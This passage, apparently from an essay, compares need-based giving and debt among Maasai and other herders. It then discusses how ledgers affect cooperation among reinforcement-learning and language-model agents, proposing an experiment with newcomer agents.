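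Aktipis and colleagues consider mixed pairs and describe need-based giving as dominant over debt. But they also compare the choice between the two rules to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other. In the strict game-theoretic sense, a dominant rule is best whatever the partner does, so the two descriptions cannot both be right. If the stag hunt comparison is correct, a need-based giver could do badly among people who insist on repayment.

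Lightner and colleagues also asked 218 Maasai in Tanzania to imagine that they had 20 cows and that an osotua partner asked for help. Some participants read that the partner had lost cattle in a drought, and others that he wanted cattle to pay for a second marriage. Participants offered 2.8 cows on average after the drought and 2.4 for the marriage, so need had a small effect on how much they offered. Only one person offered nothing. The cows were imaginary, and giving up real ones would have been much harder.

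### Why people still use debt

Cronk and Aktipis argue that the Maasai have debts as well as need-based giving because debt suits predictable needs. Ranchers in Arizona and New Mexico all have to brand their cattle, so they help one another in turn and soon drop anyone who does not return the favour. When a rancher is injured, however, neighbours help without expecting repayment beyond similar help if they ever need it. Injuries are unpredictable, so this help may never even out, and some people will be lucky enough never to need the help they have given.

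Some herders also keep debt out of their closest relationships. Campennì and colleagues cite fieldwork among the Samburu, neighbours of the Maasai, who avoid lending to brothers, in-laws and osotua partners because they could not press these people for repayment. Among the Maasai, osotua partners may not even use the words for debt and payment with each other.

Need-based giving has survived among the Maasai alongside a system of debt, which is some evidence against the claim that keeping ledgers generally displaces it. The rules that separate the two systems may protect need-based giving. Producers in the 2013 experiment had no such rules, and most stopped giving to people who could not pay. But nobody has compared the Maasai with otherwise similar herders who have no system of debt, so we don't know how much the Maasai would share without one.

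Need-based giving can also be conditional. Cronk and Aktipis point out that someone who has received help and then refuses to help others may get no help next time. Maasai herders can see one another's cattle, so poverty is hard to fake, and Aktipis and colleagues suggest that herders may choose their partners partly by reputation. A record of need and past refusals could therefore support need-based giving, even if it contained no debts.

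### Ledgers for learned agents

The closest thing to a ledger of favours among reinforcement-learning agents is the score that Song and colleagues' agents learned to keep, which fell each time a partner received help. Because the agents developed this scoring themselves, the experiment does not show how a designer's ledger would affect an existing willingness to help.

Language-model agents have worked with exact ledgers of money. The contracts in CoopEval, for example, let them attach payments to cooperation. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a Nepalese town in which 100 agents earned wages, ran businesses and could pay one another. The software accounted for every rupee. Twenty randomly chosen agents each received an extra 5,000 rupees, and at the end of two simulated weeks they still had 96.7 per cent of that money.

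Regmi and colleagues found that deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any outcome they measured, whereas switching to another language model changed all of them. The memory test used only six matched pairs of runs in each condition, so it could have missed moderate effects. They also measured economic outcomes, such as wealth and revenue, rather than how often an agent helped another at a loss. At least 94 per cent of attempts to start a conversation failed, so the agents had few opportunities to build the kind of relationship in which people stop counting favours.

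The students' game would be a better test of how a ledger affects help. An experimenter could give language-model agents no ledger, an unlimited balance or a fixed supply of tokens, and compare how they treat a newcomer with nothing to offer. In some runs the prompt should say that the newcomer has no credit because it has just arrived, and in others because it has refused to help. If agents with tokens turned away even the new arrivals, and agents without a ledger helped them, the ledger would have displaced help for partners who had done nothing wrong.
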